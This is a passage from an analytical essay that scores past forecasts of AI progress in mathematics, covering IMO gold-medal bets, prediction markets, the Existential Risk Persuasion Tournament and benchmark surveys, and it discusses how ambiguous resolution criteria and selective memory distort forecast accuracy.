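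| Manifold | After mid-June 2025 | Same | 38% | Yes | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| Manifold | Undated | AI matches the best student in 2025 | 26% | No | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Manifold | Before the 2025 contest | Gold by an already published model | 12% | Unclear | 0.77 / 0.01 | 3.06 / 0.18 |
| Burnham | July 2025 | AlphaProof wins gold, if Google publishes | 70% | Void | – | – |
| Burnham | July 2025 | AlphaProof is impressively creative, if Google publishes | 5% | Void | – | – |
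| Burnham | July 2025 | An LLM "gets 3" problems | 60% | Unclear | 0.16 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 1.32 |
| Burnham | July 2025 | An LLM solves P3 or P6, or is creative | 5% | Yes | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | AI solves the hardest 2026 problem | About 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Manifold | February 2026 | Perfect score in 2026 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | Perfect score by an open-weight model | 43% | Unclear | 0.32 / 0.18 | 1.22 / 0.81 |

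The 2022 forecasts for a gold medal were poor. Superforecasters gave it a probability of 2.3 per cent, for a log loss of 5.4 bits, whereas a forecast of 50 per cent would have lost only 1 bit. Play-money traders made the best forecasts that year.

Yudkowsky could have scored better by giving a higher probability. He had said "at least 16%", and Christiano suggested in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he name a higher figure if he wanted more credit for winning. Christiano emailed him and then treated the forecast as exactly 16 per cent. A commenter who guessed 30 per cent on intuition would have scored 1.74 bits, almost one bit better than Yudkowsky.

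### Forecasts without a clean outcome

Burnham's two AlphaProof forecasts are void because Google published a result for Deep Think instead. Burnham thought his analysis broadly applied to any program built to write formal proofs, but if another company's system were substituted, the 70 per cent would look good or bad depending on the company chosen. Harmonic's system solved five problems, enough for gold, and ByteDance's solved four and missed it.

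The 60 per cent forecast has a different problem, which is that its wording leaves unclear whether it came true. Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that at least one LLM "gets 3 IMO problems, and thus either a bronze or silver medal". Elsewhere in the article he treats three and four solved problems as much the same result, so the natural reading is "at least three". Two LLMs met that threshold by solving five, but five problems brought gold rather than the bronze or silver he forecast.

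Burnham's other LLM forecast shows that the natural reading of "gets 3" is too generous to him. Solving five problems requires solving P3 or P6, and he gave only a 5 per cent chance that an LLM would do that or find any creative solution. His forecasts therefore imply at least 55 per cent for a total of three or four and at most 5 per cent for five or six. Scored on the total, he loses at least 4.3 bits under any reading of "gets 3".

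Manifold's market on already published models could resolve yes if a model achieved a gold-medal score within the time limits or, failing that, "equivalent performance" on the problems after their release. Gemini 2.5 Pro was public before the contest, and a professor later got it to solve P1 to P5 using a scaffold whose prompts included hints. A lenient judge could count that as a yes, which would make the market's 12 per cent forecast one of the worst of 2025 rather than one of the best, as it would be under a strict judge.

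Conditions about openness cause a similar problem. The outcome of the open-weight market for 2026 depends on whether a later release of RedNote's model counts. The market's price was 46 per cent with ten traders, 40 per cent with 53 and 43 per cent with 67.

Struct's market *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, like its market for 2025, relies on the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize to confirm a win. Traders have paid 82 cents on the dollar for "yes", but a "no" would mainly result from the two organisations' rules.

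### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test of forecasters than any single bet because it had 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the 169 participants' predictions. On AI, the Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what happened.

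| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, school contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice academic questions | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts scored better than the superforecasters on all four, by an average of 1.5 bits per question. This may reflect a general expectation of fast progress rather than a better understanding of the technology. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year and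 the superforecasters' was 0.32, while the actual figure was 0.01.

The climate experts and the AI experts may not have been the same people, but a general optimism about technology would explain both results. On the AI questions, that optimism would have looked like insight. Across all the questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant.

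Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

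Trusting the simple rules may be right for most of the 38 questions, but it fails on the IMO question. A forecaster who predicted no change in 2022 would have given gold no chance and received an infinite logarithmic penalty. There was also no series of IMO results to extend.

The Institute had also hoped to learn whose views on catastrophic risk deserved more trust, but the correlations it found between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were near zero, and none was significant. So the experts' better score on the IMO is a poor reason to adopt their view of the risks over the next century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters discussed these risks for four months, with incentives to share good arguments, and that this changed neither group's views much. The next set of questions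 is due to be resolved in 2030, including one about artificial general intelligence to which superforecasters gave a probability of 1 per cent and experts 9 per cent.

### Surveys that included mathematics

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began a survey of forecasts for 2025. The 421 forecasters who took part were mostly early in their careers and inclined to expect rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40 per cent. The actual best score was 40.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

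The overall median was nearly perfect only because it combined two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2 per cent. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. The review's author had expected more than 50 per cent and had thought 75 per cent a reasonable forecast.

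The forecasters could also give a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the result. On FrontierMath, 76.5 per cent of these ranges did, close to the 80 per cent expected. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Forecasters who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

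Even the 40.7 per cent score is an uncertain basis for judging the forecasts, because it predates the corrections that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes. The 2025 forecasters correctly predicted the published score, but a corrected test might have given a different one.

The corrections may also explain why Metaculus annulled one of its questions. *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which had 143 forecasters, covered scores before September 2026. It has results for three benchmarks, but not for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* avoids this problem by counting an updated version of comparable difficulty. At one point its 33 traders gave a 57 per cent chance to a score between 60 and 80 by the end of the year.

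That market copies a question from the AI Digest's next survey, introduced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey's questions run to the end of the year, so a full review isn't possible until then. Planned Obsolescence's author did an early review in August of predictions in five areas. Each area had one task given an 80 per cent chance of being done by the end of the year and a harder one given 20 per cent. Mathematics was clearly ahead of the predictions. Its harder task was to write a paper good enough for a top journal, and by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. But several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to publish, so the author called the outcome ambiguous.

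The author estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted. Some of this difference may come from the choice of tasks, since tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. Reviewing the forecasts in August also makes them look too cautious, because by then AI could already have succeeded at a task but could not yet have failed at one for good.

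### Too slow, then wrong in both directions

In 2021 and 2022, nearly everyone who made numerical forecasts of AI progress in mathematics underestimated it. The IMO result alone would be weak evidence of a systematic error. Christiano gave a gold medal an 8 per cent chance, and if the true chance had been 24 per cent, the medal would have been only three times as likely. The evidence is much stronger with the benchmarks included, since forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

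After 2024, some forecasts were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Manifold's market price for a gold medal fell as the contest approached, and Burnham gave too little weight to an LLM solving P3. But Metaculus forecasters gave roughly even odds that a publicly available LLM would win gold by December 2025, and the systems that reached 35 points in July 2025 were not public. Several public models had perfect scores by July 2026, which was still within the middle half of the forecast's range of dates. Anyone who answered yes to Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* was also too optimistic.

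There is little evidence that forecasts about the IMO itself were too optimistic. The only evidence is a predicted date that was some months early and a market with four traders. The clear overestimates were in forecasts about benchmarks.

### Nineteen rows, two contests

Eight rows of the table depend on one event, AI systems reaching gold-medal scores in July 2025. Multiplying the probabilities that Christiano, Yudkowsky and the tournament's two groups gave to gold produces about 1 in 40,000, which would be the chance of four independent events. Christiano put the chance of this one event at about 1 in 12.

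Although the tournament's four AI questions were separate, better language models determined the results on all of them. A group that underestimated language models in general would have gotten all four wrong for the same reason. The same systems also determined how Burnham's LLM forecasts turned out.

One can estimate how many contests it would take to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose the true chance of some result is 30 per cent every year, and one forecaster says 30 while another says 8. The first gains an average of

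0.3 × log₂(0.30/0.08) + 0.7 × log₂(0.70/0.92) ≈ 0.30 bits

per contest. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster require 4.3 bits, or about 15 contests. The IMO has given two informative results since the 2022 forecasts.

### The forecasts people remember

People quote a forecast when it leads to a bet between well-known rivals or turns out to be very wrong, and they rarely write about the years when it did well. Christiano's 8 per cent covered four contests. Spread evenly, that is about 2 per cent for each, which gives an almost perfect Brier score for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and a score of 0.96 for 2025. The average is 0.24, about the same as for a forecaster who said 50 per cent every year. This is only an illustration, because he would probably have put more weight on the later contests.

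The date on which a forecast is scored has a similar effect. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says that prediction markets had given gold a low probability that year. That was true in the last weeks before the announcement, when Manifold's price fell to about 26 per cent, but it had earlier been 77 per cent. The market's Brier score is 0.55 at the later price and 0.05 at the earlier one.

Reviews of the field can be selective too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's project as showing that forecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. That is true of the forecasts he commissioned in 2021. The next year's forecasts for MATH were much more accurate, but they are a less striking example. Metaculus has also complained that its critics are selective. In an analysis of all its AI questions, it found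 that its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines, and that the claim of near-chance performance on yes-or-no questions relied on a small subset of questions or a questionable assumption.

### How the choice of problems changes a score

An unusual paper can make a good forecast look bad. A well-informed forecaster, using the papers from 2000 to 2024, would give the system discussed earlier, with a difficulty ceiling of 25, a 4 per cent chance of solving at least five problems. A forecaster who wrongly put its ceiling at 35 would say 56 per cent.

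The system would have solved five problems on the 2025 paper, so the well-informed forecaster would have scored 0.92 and the mistaken one 0.19, where lower is better. On 24 of the 25 earlier papers, the well-informed forecaster would have done better, scoring 0.002 against the mistaken forecaster's 0.31.

An unusual exam paper can also improve a forecast's score. Christiano's forecast of 4 per cent for the hardest problem has the best score in the table, at 0.06 bits. The hardest problem in 2025 was the tiling problem, and Burnham pointed out for Epoch AI that failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. On the earlier estimate of their ability, the gold-medal models had a 10 per cent chance of solving it, but would have had a 45 per cent chance with an ordinary hard problem rated 40. A single success on the hardest problem would have worsened Christiano's score to 4.64 bits.

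TheBayesian, in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, suggested that the 2025 olympiad was easy enough that DeepMind's 2024 systems could have won gold. Their average success rates by subject imply about a 35 per cent chance of solving all of P2 to P5, and gold also required P1, a combinatorics problem. The true chance may have been higher, because those averages include much harder problems. If TheBayesian is right, people who bet on an AI winning gold in 2025 because they expected progress could have won even if the systems had not improved since the previous summer.
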